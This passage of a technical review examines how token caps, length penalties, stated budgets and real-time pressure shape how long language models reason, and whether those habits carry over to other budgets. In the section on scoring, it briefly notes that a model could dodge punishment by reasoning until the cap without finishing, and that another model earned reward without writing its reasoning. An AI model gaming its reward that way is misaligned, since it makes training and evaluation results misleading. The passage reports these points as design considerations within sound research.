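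The best division of tokens varied by game. Out of 8,000 tokens per step, the quick model's best share was about 5,000 in Freeway, a game about crossing traffic, but about 2,000 in Snake and the cooking game Overcooked. A designer has to find these numbers by trial and error, and they don't change with the urgency of the situation.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) used hand-written triggers instead. A fast model chose a command every half second in the shooting game Doom. If its confidence was low, or it was stuck or repeating itself, a slower model began to reason while the game continued. No version reached the exit in 33 games. Following the slower model's plans helped the agent explore more of the map, but so did a simple rule that made it explore whenever a trigger went off. The improvement may therefore have come largely from sticking to a plan, although agents using the simple rule died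 more often.

Another approach is to do the slow thinking where it delays fewer moves. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it wrote programs that monitored the screen and clicked for it, and its pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) had a slow model think between games and a fast model play. The slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, which was built for quick choices, took about half a second. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six, but in live play it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 to Jev's 13.5. After two rounds in which GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions for it, Jev averaged 24.2.

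### Training a language model while the world moves

In these designs, people set the rules for dividing the time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a small language model, Qwen3-4B, when to stop reasoning. The model trains on Snake and Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road without being hit. The game advances after a set number of tokens, and if the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the frog stays where it is.

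They compared this agent with one trained in a game that paused while the agent planned, and with another that had to choose a move within every step. The table gives results for a Frogger task that none of the three agents had trained on, in which the frog must cross the road and return.

| How the agent trained | Tokens per step | Failed by not acting | Failed by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
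| The game waited | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| The game waited | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| It had to move every step | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| It had to move every step | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| The game kept moving | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| The game kept moving | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The agent that trained in a waiting game never made a wrong move, but cars hit it while it was thinking. The agent that had to move every step couldn't spend two or three steps working out a difficult crossing, even when the frog was safe. The agent that trained in a moving game could let a few steps pass when that seemed worth the risk. It sometimes thought too long and sometimes too little, but it made far fewer mistakes overall when time was short. With 400 tokens per step, an agent could usually finish reasoning within a single step, so being able to choose how long to think brought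 no advantage.

The best results required both training in a moving game and adding new observations to the model's text while it was still reasoning. In Snake with 100 tokens per step, the training raised the score from 0.03 to 0.54, and the added observations had little effect. With 200 tokens per step, the observations raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94, because the model could notice changes and revise its plan.

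The other important addition was to start with a loose time limit and tighten it during training. The researchers began with 1,600 tokens per step and lowered the limit at regular intervals, by about a fifth every 40 training updates when the target was 50 tokens. At 100 tokens per step, this gradual tightening raised the Snake score from 0.57 to 0.90. If the limit is tight from the beginning, the agent may settle for quick moves before it has learned to plan well.

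## Token caps and length penalties in language models

Most reasoning models learn from problems that stay the same while the model thinks, such as questions in mathematics. The only measure of time in this training is the number of tokens the model writes. Designers can cap that number, subtract a penalty from the reward for each token, or do both.

### Sampling, scoring and cutting off

In a typical training step, a model writes a group of perhaps eight or twelve answers to one question. A program compares each final result with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. The algorithm makes every token in the right answers slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones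 slightly less likely.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each answer as an episode that ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches the token cap. An answer that reaches the cap usually contains no final result, so it scores 0. A sound argument that needed another hundred tokens therefore gets the same score as nonsense.

In the basic set-up, the model's input doesn't mention the cap. Training can still shape when the model finishes, because a fixed cap always falls at the same point and the input includes everything the model has written so far. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of answers hit the cap at the start of training, and the share fell as the model adapted.

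Some designers rely on the pressure to finish before the cap. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, used a second model to find the first mistake in each wrong answer, so that training could treat the sound reasoning before it more leniently. They withheld this leniency from answers that hit the cap, because a model could otherwise have avoided much of the punishment for a wrong answer by reasoning correctly until the cap without finishing.

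### What each measure rewards

A simple invented model shows how a cap and a penalty differ. Suppose that after n tokens of thought the chance of a right answer is

$$p(n) = 1 - e^{-n/m}$$

where m is larger for harder problems, and that the model can't tell whether it is already right. Under a cap, the expected reward is p(n) up to the cap and zero beyond it. More thought never hurts until the cap arrives, just as the person with exactly four seconds to watch the dots had no reason to answer early. Under a penalty of c per token, the expected reward is p(n) − cn, and the best length is

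$$n = m\,\ln\frac{1}{cm}$$

if cm is less than 1. If it is 1 or more, even the first token costs more than it brings, so the model should answer at once.

| Difficulty, m | Accuracy if the model uses a full cap of 4,000 tokens | Best length with a penalty of 0.0001 per token | Accuracy at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 782 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 3,219 | 80% |
| 8,000 | 39% | 1,785 | 20% |
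| 12,000 | 28% | 0 | 0% |

The penalty favours thinking longest about problems of medium difficulty, as the reward rate did in the drift-diffusion model. On the easiest problem, it saves more than 3,000 tokens but lowers accuracy by two points. On the hardest, it leads the model to give up a 28% chance of success.

The cap keeps the model working on hard problems but doesn't reward short answers to easy ones. In the easiest case, accuracy is already 99% after 1,000 tokens, so an answer of that length earns nearly the same reward as one four times as long. Other influences, including quirks of the learning algorithm, can then determine the length.

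### Committing early on hard problems

Answers vary in length, so a model can't reliably finish exactly at the cap. Suppose a hard problem has two approaches. A shortcut takes 1,000 tokens and is right 20% of the time. A careful derivation is right 70% of the time when the model finishes it, but only a quarter of attempts finish within 4,000 tokens.

| Cap | Success with the shortcut | Share of derivations finished | Success with the derivation |
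|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 20% | 25% | 17.5% |
| 16,000 tokens | 20% | 90% | 63% |

With the shorter cap, training favours the shortcut, although the derivation is the better method. The model learns to settle on an answer early because the cap prevents it from earning the reward that longer reasoning would have brought. This habit can persist even if the designer later raises the cap, because the model by then rarely attempts the derivation and training has few successful examples to reinforce.

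Early commitment should mostly be a problem on hard questions, since on easy ones the careful method also fits under the cap. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several small models on mathematics problems and found that ThinkPrune, a model trained to fit its reasoning under a cap, often stopped well before reaching its token limit. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, ThinkPrune scored 15.2% with 2,000 tokens, slightly above the original model's 14.8%. With 10,000 tokens it scored 27.8%, slightly below the original's 28.9%. Early commitment would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the gaps are about a point or less.

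Models can also keep reasoning after they are told to answer. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a small model to imitate long worked solutions. When they gave it 256 tokens to think and then asked for its answer, it often kept correcting itself, and 75% of its responses were incomplete. They then used reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1 for unfinished answers and a higher reward for shorter correct ones. Answers kept hitting the limit for the first 2,000 training steps, then shrank to about 350 tokens.

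The retrained model used about 42% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on grade-school problems was 9.2 percentage points higher. The experiment combined a cut-off with a reward for brevity, so we can't separate their effects. Problems this easy seldom need long working, so the improvement doesn't show whether the same training would make a model answer too soon on harder ones.

### Several problems under one cap

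A designer can give a model a reason to save tokens without a length penalty by putting several problems under one cap. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model had to solve three problems in a single response of at most 5,120 tokens, and its accuracy reward was the share it got right. Thinking longer about one problem therefore left fewer tokens for the next.

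If the problems in the earlier example with m at 200, 2,000 and 8,000 shared 5,120 tokens, the best division would be about 770, 3,090 and 1,260. A penalty of about 0.000107 per token would produce the same division. The shared cap acts like a penalty whose size depends on the problems in the batch. With three easy problems, the implied penalty would be almost zero. The model has to judge how many tokens the later problems will need, which is possible because it can read all three before it starts.

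After this training, Yang and colleagues tested the models on one problem at a time. A model with 4 billion parameters used 16 to 32% fewer tokens than before and scored higher on all five tests. A model with 1.5 billion parameters used 40 to 63% fewer tokens. It improved on three tests but lost 3.8 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 6.7 on AIME 2025. The paper's abstract describes accuracy as consistently maintained or improved, but these two losses contradict that. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's loss there amounts to two problems and the larger model's gain of 13.3 points to four.

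Another approach is to penalise only the tokens that seem least useful. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, treated stretches of text as essential if the model gave its chosen tokens unusually high probability, and treated the rest as redundant. They penalised redundant tokens only when the whole answer exceeded a length limit, and in one version they tightened this limit during training.

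The new training cut a 4-billion-parameter model from 6,132 tokens per answer to 2,026, while its accuracy stayed at about 62%. A smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, went from 4,741 tokens to 1,698 but lost 3.5 points of accuracy. These comparisons probably favor the shorter answers, because the test cut answers off at 8,192 tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model had averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME before the new training, so the limit must have ended many of its attempts. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because it may drop just when the model finds a mistake.

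### Length that the algorithm adds

When answers grow longer during training, it is tempting to conclude that the model has learned to think more. Some of the growth may come from the arithmetic of the learning algorithm instead. Liu and colleagues examined GRPO, which, besides subtracting the group's average, divides each answer's influence by its length. The weight on each token in answer i is

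$$w_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma\,|o_i|}$$

where R is the reward, R̄ the group's average, σ its standard deviation and |o| the number of tokens. This is the effect that lengthened wrong answers in Fatemi and colleagues' experiment with PPO. If two wrong answers have 500 and 5,000 tokens, the algorithm discourages each token of the longer one only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, it encourages the tokens of short ones more strongly. Right answers should therefore become shorter and wrong ones longer, although the reward itself ignores length.

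Dividing by σ also distorts training. If one of eight answers is right, σ is about 0.33, compared with 0.5 if four are right. Questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore have more influence than their rewards alone would give them.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, called the result Dr. GRPO, and trained a small model with each version. Answers grew longer under both as accuracy rose. Once the accuracy gains slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO but largely levelled off under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers to test questions. Some of the growth under GRPO was therefore useful thinking, and some came from dividing by length. The researchers also found division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked.

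It is less clear how much this bias matters elsewhere. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone, as the explanation predicts. But in *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to 100 easy questions only from 281 to 295 tokens, and the length of right answers didn't change. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges the effect minor in GRPO, where updates that encourage answers roughly balance those that discourage them. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm, where right answers dominate the updates and responses get shorter.

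Even without the division by length, training can change how much a model writes. Han and colleagues studied a version of GRPO in which every token counts equally. They measured the overall pressure toward longer answers as

$$\Phi = N\sigma\,(L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{wrong}})$$

where N is the number of answers in the group and the two L's are average lengths. The pressure is positive only when right answers are longer than wrong ones to the same question. This version therefore amplifies whatever link between length and success already exists in the model's answers, whether or not the extra length caused the success.

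That link can favour short answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO, apparently because it could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning.

Training on some questions can also lengthen answers to others. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) finds that answers lengthened even on questions the model always solved. When every answer in a group is right, all the scores equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that group. The extra length must therefore have come from training on other questions. On hard problems, the model learned to write words such as "wait" and "however" more often, which tend to start another stretch of reasoning. It used them on easy problems too because the same network answers both.

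A rise in average length is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned when thinking helps. The evidence would be better if the model thought longer on the questions where doing so raises accuracy, and if the length of its thinking changed little when the designer switched to a different way of averaging.

### Stating the budget in the question

A fixed cap can produce only one habit. To get a model that works with several budgets, a designer can state the budget, much as Pardo and colleagues gave their robots a clock. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 512 tokens" to each training question. They drew the number at random between 100 and 4,000 and used the reward

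$$r = \text{correct} - 0.0003\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n\rvert$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. An answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, so running that far over is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. Stopping 1,000 tokens early loses just as much, even if the model has already solved the problem. This version, L1-Exact, therefore has a reason to pad its easy answers.

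After 700 training steps, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, for 120 more, in which the number could also be an upper limit. For those questions the reward was

$$r = \text{correct}\times\text{clip}\bigl(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\;0,\;1\bigr)$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A right answer that uses the whole allowance earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and one slightly over the limit still earns something. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so, as with a discount on correct answers, nothing directly discourages a long failure.

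On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target, but answers that were too long offset those that were too short in this average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was about 18%. The average error was 21% on tests of general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge, neither of which was part of the training. The largest errors occurred when the researchers asked for long reasoning about factual questions, which require little reasoning. Another 500 training steps cut the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy with large budgets.

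L1-Exact scored about one point lower than the same starting model trained with a 4,000-token cap and no length instructions. L1-Max matched that model, often with as few as half the tokens L1-Exact used. Both did far better than S1, which cuts off a model's reasoning or inserts "Wait" to prolong it, leading by 20 to 25 points with 512 or 1,024 tokens. These results count against the view of Yang and colleagues that explicit length penalties cause training to collapse.

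A smaller budget also changed what the model wrote. Words associated with checking and correction were about half as common in 512-token answers as in 4,096-token ones. In one example, the model had to add 104,976 and 186,624. With 512 tokens, it wrote 391,600 and gave a wrong final answer. With 3,600 tokens, it wrote the correct sum, 291,600, checked the square root and got the problem right. A single example can't show that checking made the difference, but it illustrates how a tight budget can leave less room for checking.

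The Korean company NAVER used the same method to train its model, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). It applied both L1 rewards, with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. It trained the model for about 300 steps on exact lengths and then about 100 on upper limits, to shorten the reasoning where possible.

Other products offer named levels of effort, such as the low to very high settings that researchers used with GPT-6 Astra in real-time games. A named level lets the developer allot more tokens to hard questions, but it doesn't set a number, so users can't measure whether the model has gone over.

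### Reminders during the answer

A model may have trouble following a token budget stated at the start of a question when it reasons for thousands of tokens. Wen and colleagues therefore inserted eight special marker tokens into the reasoning, one for each eighth of the budget, so a model with 2,000 tokens saw one every 250. The same eight markers work for any budget. In tests, they did better than no markers and better than a new marker every 50 or 250 tokens.

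Training began with 41,000 worked examples. The researchers set each budget by rounding the solution's length up to the next multiple of 50, so that the model would learn to stop when it had finished instead of using up the budget. They then used GRPO with a reward of 0.7 for a right answer, 0.15 for the right format and up to 0.15 for a length close to the budget. The reward penalized running over much more than falling short, and an answer 25% over budget lost the whole length reward. The budget started at 6,000 tokens and fell in stages to 2,000, before a final stage that mixed all four budgets.

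The table shows results on MATH-500. When a response exceeded the token limit, the test stopped the reasoning and allowed 50 more tokens for a final answer, so a response that ran over could still be correct.

| Training completed | Finished within 2,000 tokens | Accuracy with 2,000 | Finished within 10,000 tokens | Accuracy with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000-token stage | 47.0% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
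| All stages down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 85.2% |
| Final mixed stage | 79.8% | 81.6% | 97.2% | 87.4% |

Training with small budgets made the model much better at finishing in time. With the final mixture, it finished in time somewhat less often at 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy at 10,000 tokens rose by about two points. The model answered each of 500 problems once, so two points is only ten problems.

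On MATH-500 and another competition test, the finished model was 4.2 points more accurate across budgets than the original and 5.7 points more accurate than ThinkPrune. On AIME, all three were about equal. Reminders can help a model fit its working into the available space, but only if the model is able to shorten its solution.

*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also states a budget but shrinks it steadily during training. The length reward is highest when the reasoning uses exactly the stated number of tokens and falls to zero at twice that number. Because every question at a given stage has the same budget, the method seems better suited to making a model concise than to teaching it to follow many different instructions.

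### Preparing for an unknown cut-off

A model can also learn to work within many token budgets without knowing which one applies. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) let a model think for up to 8,000 tokens, then made copies of its reasoning cut off at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The model wrote four short answers from each copy, and the reward was a weighted average of the scores at the four cutoffs.

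With equal weights, a model that solves a problem within 2,000 tokens and keeps its answer earns 1. If it needs 5,000 tokens, it earns 0.5 because it is right only at the last two points. If it needs 7,000, it earns 0.25. Under an ordinary 8,000-token cap, all three would earn 1. The random cut-off rewards solving the problem sooner, like the uncertain deadline in the sampling example. A failed attempt still earns zero whatever its length, so giving up early on a hard problem brings no advantage.

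Scoring partial reasoning also reduces the pressure to commit to an answer early, because the model can continue a long derivation and still earn credit for its best guess at the cut-off.

| Training method | Average accuracy across 32 budgets | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO (with Liu and colleagues' corrections) | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, full budget only | 44.9% | 52.7% |
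| Qi and colleagues' method, four equally weighted budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The results are averages over five mathematics tests for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Random budgets account for 1.1 of the 3 points gained across budgets. The rest came from the method's other changes, which trained the model separately to answer from unfinished reasoning and made the learning signal less noisy. Accuracy with the full budget hardly changed, so training with early cut-offs did little harm there. The researchers also tried two length penalties, which shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy and made training unstable.

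Unlike L1, this model can't plan for a particular limit, so it may start on a promising approach that needs 3,000 tokens when only 2,000 are available. But its user doesn't have to choose a budget in advance and can stop it when the answer seems good enough or the computer is needed for something else.

### Thinking that leaves no tokens

All these methods count written tokens, but a model also computes in its layers each time it produces a token, and it may work out part of a problem there without writing it down. Under a strong length penalty, training could favour answers that skip written steps the layers can handle. The number of tokens would then fall by more than the amount of thinking.

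There is a limit to how much a model can work out without writing intermediate steps, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. In Hanna and Corrado's test, Qwen2.5-7B rarely got a long sum right when it had to answer immediately. The limit depends on the model and the problem, so a cap of 1,000 tokens doesn't restrict every model equally.

Token counts can also be a misleading measure of computation when models differ in size. In one of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 1,476 tokens per answer and one with 0.6 billion averaged 2,023. The larger model wrote about a quarter fewer tokens but used about ten times as much computation per answer, because the computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

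## Whether a deliberation policy carries over to another budget

Agents often work under budgets that differ from the ones they trained with. A developer may train a model with a cap of 8,000 tokens, and then one user may allow it 2,000 and another 100,000. Whether its way of thinking carries over depends on three separate questions:

- Does extra thinking still improve the agent's decisions?
- Does the agent choose to do the extra thinking?
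- Does it stop at the right point?

An agent can benefit from extra thinking time without choosing to use it. The Sokoban network solved more levels when researchers made it wait six extra steps, but it didn't take those steps by itself. Another agent might have the opposite problem and keep thinking until any budget runs out, long after thinking has stopped helping.

An agent with a larger budget shouldn't always think more. If the limit in the earlier sampling example rises from 4 samples to 400, the agent should still stop at a lead of two, because each additional sample carries a penalty.

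Researchers call it *extrapolation* when raising an agent's test budget above its training budget improves its performance. An agent that decides for itself how long to think extrapolates only if extra thinking helps and the agent chooses to do it.

### A test with longer and shorter budgets

A good experiment would train agents under one budget, then test them with a quarter of it, the same amount, and four times as much. Some agents would receive the test budget as an input and others would not.

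| Test budget | Agent not told | Agent told |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the training budget | Shows how often the usual habit runs out of time | Shows whether the agent switches to quicker methods |
| The same | Gives the baseline | Shows whether the announcement alone changes anything |
| Four times the training budget | Shows whether the agent keeps going when it is still unsure | Shows whether it thinks longer on the questions where that helps |

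Researchers should run every test on each agent under two conditions. In the first, they fix the amount of thinking to find out whether more of it improves decisions. In the second, the agent decides when to stop, which shows how much of the available thinking it uses. To judge its stopping point, they can compare its score with the best score from any fixed amount, and with the score of an agent trained under the test budget from the start.

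An agent can use a stated budget only if it has learned what the number means, so the informed agents have to train with several budgets. Some of the test budgets should lie outside the range used in training, whereas the Speed Go tests used only clock lengths within it.

If the agents keep learning during the test, researchers should score the first few trials separately. Otherwise, an agent that starts with a poor habit and quickly replaces it would look like one whose habit was right from the start.

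Unfinished answers also need to be counted separately from wrong ones. Suppose two models each get 40% of questions right with 2,000 tokens. One finishes every answer and gets 60% wrong. The other finishes only 45% of its answers and gets nearly all of those right, so a larger budget will probably help it far more. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats an answer that hits the token limit as an incomplete observation. The researchers know that it needed more tokens, but not how many or whether it would have been right. Leaving such answers out would make the two models' accuracies appear to be 40% and 89%.

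### What the wrong threshold loses

The drift-diffusion model can exactly quantify the failure that occurs when an agent learns one threshold and keeps it after the wait changes. In the earlier example, the best threshold was 0.484 with 1.3 seconds of other time in each trial and 1.118 with 5.3 seconds.

| Correct answers per minute | 1.3 seconds of other time | 5.3 seconds of other time |
|---|---|---|
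| With the best threshold | 28.7 | 8.7 |
| With the threshold from the other condition | 24.6 | 7.9 |
| From guessing at once | 23.1 | 5.7 |
| Reward lost by keeping the old threshold | 14.1% | 9.8% |

An agent that moves from short waits to long ones answers too quickly and loses 9.8% of the reward it could have earned. An agent that moves from long waits to short ones deliberates for too long and loses 14.1%.

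These losses look modest partly because guessing already produces many correct answers. With short waits, the best threshold yields 5.6 more correct answers per minute than guessing, while the carried-over threshold yields only 1.5 more, so the agent loses nearly three quarters of the benefit of deliberating. The agent that answers too hastily after the waits lengthen loses a little over a quarter of that benefit.

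An agent can lose much more if its training budget determined which method it learned. In the earlier example, a model that learned the shortcut under a short cap still gets only 20% right with 16,000 tokens, while the derivation would get 63%. Changing when it stops can't close that gap, because the model isn't attempting the derivation.

### The case against transfer

The argument that deliberation policies should not transfer has four steps:

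1. Training rewards only answers that arrive within the training budget.
2. The agent therefore learns to stop at a point that suits that budget.
3. It can't observe that the budget has changed, so it still stops there.
4. If something makes it continue, it reaches situations that it never met in training, and it may handle them badly.

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain the limits of language models similarly. They expect a model to finish too early on hard problems because training did not reward longer answers. When a model does go past its usual length, they add, it is continuing text unlike any in its training, and its reasoning often becomes repetitive.

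The second step doesn't always follow from the first, because an agent may learn to stop when the evidence is strong enough, regardless of the time, and that rule can suit many budgets. A designer can remove the third step by giving the agent a clock, as with the Hopper robot that dived only near the end of its episode.

The fourth step depends on the task. A robot that only has to keep hopping encounters few new states, whereas Swimmer drifted into states that were unfamiliar to its network. A language model's input always changes as it writes, so for it the step depends on whether the hundredth paragraph requires anything the tenth did not.

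### The case for transfer

The argument on the other side starts from a different idea of what the agent has learned:

1. It has learned a procedure that it can repeat, such as proposing an answer, checking it and trying again.
2. Its checks are good enough to recognise a right answer.
3. Later rounds are similar enough to the ones it practised.
4. It stops when an answer passes the check, so a larger budget allows more rounds.

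Suppose each attempt takes 500 tokens and is right 10% of the time, independently of the others. A budget of 4,000 tokens allows 8 attempts, and a budget of 16,000 allows 32. If the agent's checks are perfect, it fails only when every attempt is wrong, which happens with probability 0.9⁸ (about 43%) at 4,000 tokens and 0.9³² (about 3%) at 16,000.

| Quality of the check | Success with 8 attempts | Success with 32 attempts |
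|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 57% | 97% |
| Accepts one wrong answer in 20 | 49% | 69% |
| No check, so the agent picks any attempt | 10% | 10% |

A small rate of false acceptance limits how much more time can help. In the middle row, 10% of attempts are right and pass, while 4.5% are wrong but pass. About 31% of accepted answers are therefore wrong, so success can't rise above 69%, however many attempts the budget allows.

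Telling the agent its budget can also help a policy carry over. Language models trained with many stated token budgets can adjust how much they write, if their training covered a suitable range.

### Open models beyond their training budgets

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ten open language models on AIME 2025. The models wrote up to about 32,000 tokens, which the researchers put at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the training budgets. The researchers cut the answers off at various lengths and scored what remained. Accuracy generally levelled off at around 16,000 tokens and rose little from there to 32,000.

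This shows that the models did not extrapolate well without intervention, but it doesn't show why. An answer that ended after 10,000 tokens gets the same score with a cut-off at 16,000 or 32,000, so the curve could be flat because the models stopped early or because they continued without making progress.

These models were from 2025 or earlier and had at most 32 billion parameters. More recently, *LEAPS* (2026) varied the budget between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens on tasks that require a model to find patterns or track changes in very long texts, and reported that "more thinking does not help". With a budget of 16,000, many models ran out of tokens on some of these tasks, so the result can't be explained only by models stopping early. In one failed attempt, a model tracked swaps of cups one by one until it ran out of tokens.

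Long reasoning can also be a sign of difficulty. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained with caps of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The larger cap led to longer and more varied reasoning, but answers with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning were right more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for those with more than 1,024. The paper suggests that the long answers often reflect confusion. Harder questions probably account for part of the difference, and only a test that fixed the amount of thinking on each question could separate the two explanations.

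### Checking in Countdown and multiplication

Setlur and colleagues also tested whether extrapolation depends on being able to check an answer. They trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on two tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine a set of numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Finding the equation may take many attempts, but checking one takes a few easy calculations. The other task was to multiply two five-digit numbers, where checking the whole answer takes about as much work as multiplying them again.

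In Countdown, models trained with budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens kept improving with test budgets 8 to 16 times as large. But in multiplication, a sixteenfold increase in the budget raised accuracy by at most 2%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the multiplication model on worked examples in which stronger models checked smaller steps along the way. After reinforcement learning, this version did extrapolate. That supports the idea that checking matters, but the examples also contained correct multiplications, so the experiment changed more than the model's habit of checking.

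Learning from wrong answers seems to have been important as well. When training makes a wrong answer less likely, it also makes the marker that ends the answer less likely, so the model becomes more likely to continue at that point, perhaps with another check. If continuing sometimes leads to a right answer, training reinforces the longer attempt.

To test this, Setlur and colleagues trained models that learned only from right answers. In Countdown, these models' answers stopped getting longer, and the models stopped adding checks and tried fewer distinct equations as training went on. On hard mathematics problems, doubling the test budget widened the lead that models that had also learned from their mistakes held over these models. But when a model couldn't check its multiplications well, learning from mistakes did not make it check more often.

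Longer answers did better here because they contained more useful attempts. Dividing by the length of an answer can also make answers grow longer, even when accuracy doesn't improve.

### Why the longest training budget was not the best

Setlur and colleagues trained models on the easier third of a mathematics set with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, then tested each model with several token budgets.

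Of the three models, trained with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the 4,000-token model did best when the test allowed 4,000 tokens, but it did not improve when the test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. It had learned to stop early, often with a wrong answer. The 8,000-token model made the best use of larger budgets, and it beat the 16,000-token model even when both had 16,000 tokens.

The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning from very long answers. A single score at the end gives little information about which of thousands of tokens were useful, so training becomes noisy. A longer budget gives a model room to learn to check and retry, but it can also make that habit harder to learn. An agent trained under the test budget is therefore a useful comparison in a transfer experiment, but an agent trained under a different budget could outperform it.

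The difficulty of the training problems also affected how well the policy carried over to a larger budget. At the training cap of 8,000 tokens, a model trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard problems scored 58.9% on a similar mixture, while one trained only on easy problems scored 54.3%. On AIME 2025 with 32,000 tokens, the model trained only on easy problems did best. Many hard problems need more than 8,000 tokens, so training on them under that cap penalized long attempts and taught the model to answer briefly. If the researchers had tested only at the training budget, they would have chosen the model that extrapolated less well.

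The researchers therefore raised the difficulty and the budget together. As a rule of thumb, they pick the smallest budget that, if doubled, would improve the current model's score by no more than a fifth. The final model, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on easy problems with a budget of 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with 16,000. It solved 43.8% of AIME 2025 problems on a single try, compared with 35.5% for the model it started from, and its accuracy kept rising up to 32,000 tokens. It also gained more from extra tokens than when the researchers prolonged its reasoning by inserting the word "Wait".

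Setlur and colleagues report that beyond a certain length, the model tended to repeat itself, and that this was the main obstacle to longer reasoning.

### Summarising and starting again

Wu and colleagues tried to extend a model's reasoning without making it work at unfamiliar lengths. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs and discards the rest. It then starts again with only the problem and the summary, and can repeat this many times. Twelve rounds provide a budget of 192,000 tokens, but the model never has to continue a text much longer than those it trained on.

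The researchers began with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of its answers ended within 16,000 tokens, so they infer that its developer had used a cap of about that size. They then trained the model to reason from its own summaries. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest, they report that accuracy rose from about 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000.

The paper describes this rise as the trained model's gain from a larger budget. But the starting figure may be the original model's score, since that model scored 39.8% with 16,000 tokens. If so, training accounts for part of the rise. Results with 192,000 tokens help separate the effect of training from that of the larger budget.

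| Model and method | Token budget | Accuracy on HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one continuous answer | 16,000 | 39.8% |
| Original model, refining its full previous answer | 192,000 | 50.0% |
| Original model, restarting from summaries | 192,000 | 56.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a 32,000-token cap, then restarting from summaries | 192,000 | 60.2% |
| Training to reason from summaries | 192,000 | 66.3% |

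Giving the original model more rounds with summaries raised its accuracy by about 17 points, and the special training added almost 10. So even without that training, the model could benefit from far more thinking than it chose to do in one answer.

Unfamiliar situations also seem to matter, even with summaries. In a second stage of training, the model practised on summaries saved from later rounds. This stage raised its AIME 2025 score by 2.7 points with a budget of 16,000 tokens and by 9.4 points with 192,000. Without the saved summaries, it added only about 4 points at the larger budget. The practice helped most when the model had many rounds to complete, as one would expect if it otherwise handled later rounds poorly.

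The extra rounds made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve and also helped it solve new ones. Wu and colleagues collected problems that the original model had failed in all 256 separate attempts. With summaries and a budget of 256,000 tokens, the original model solved 20% of them in at least one of 16 tries, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. The training used only mathematics, but it also raised the model's score with summaries on a set of science problems from 29.5% to 34.1%.

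The summarising model scored 74.9% on AIME 2025, below two models that specialised in long continuous reasoning, which scored 79.4% and 81.3%. It scored higher than they did on the newer tests, which Wu and colleagues give more weight because models are less likely to have seen those problems in training.

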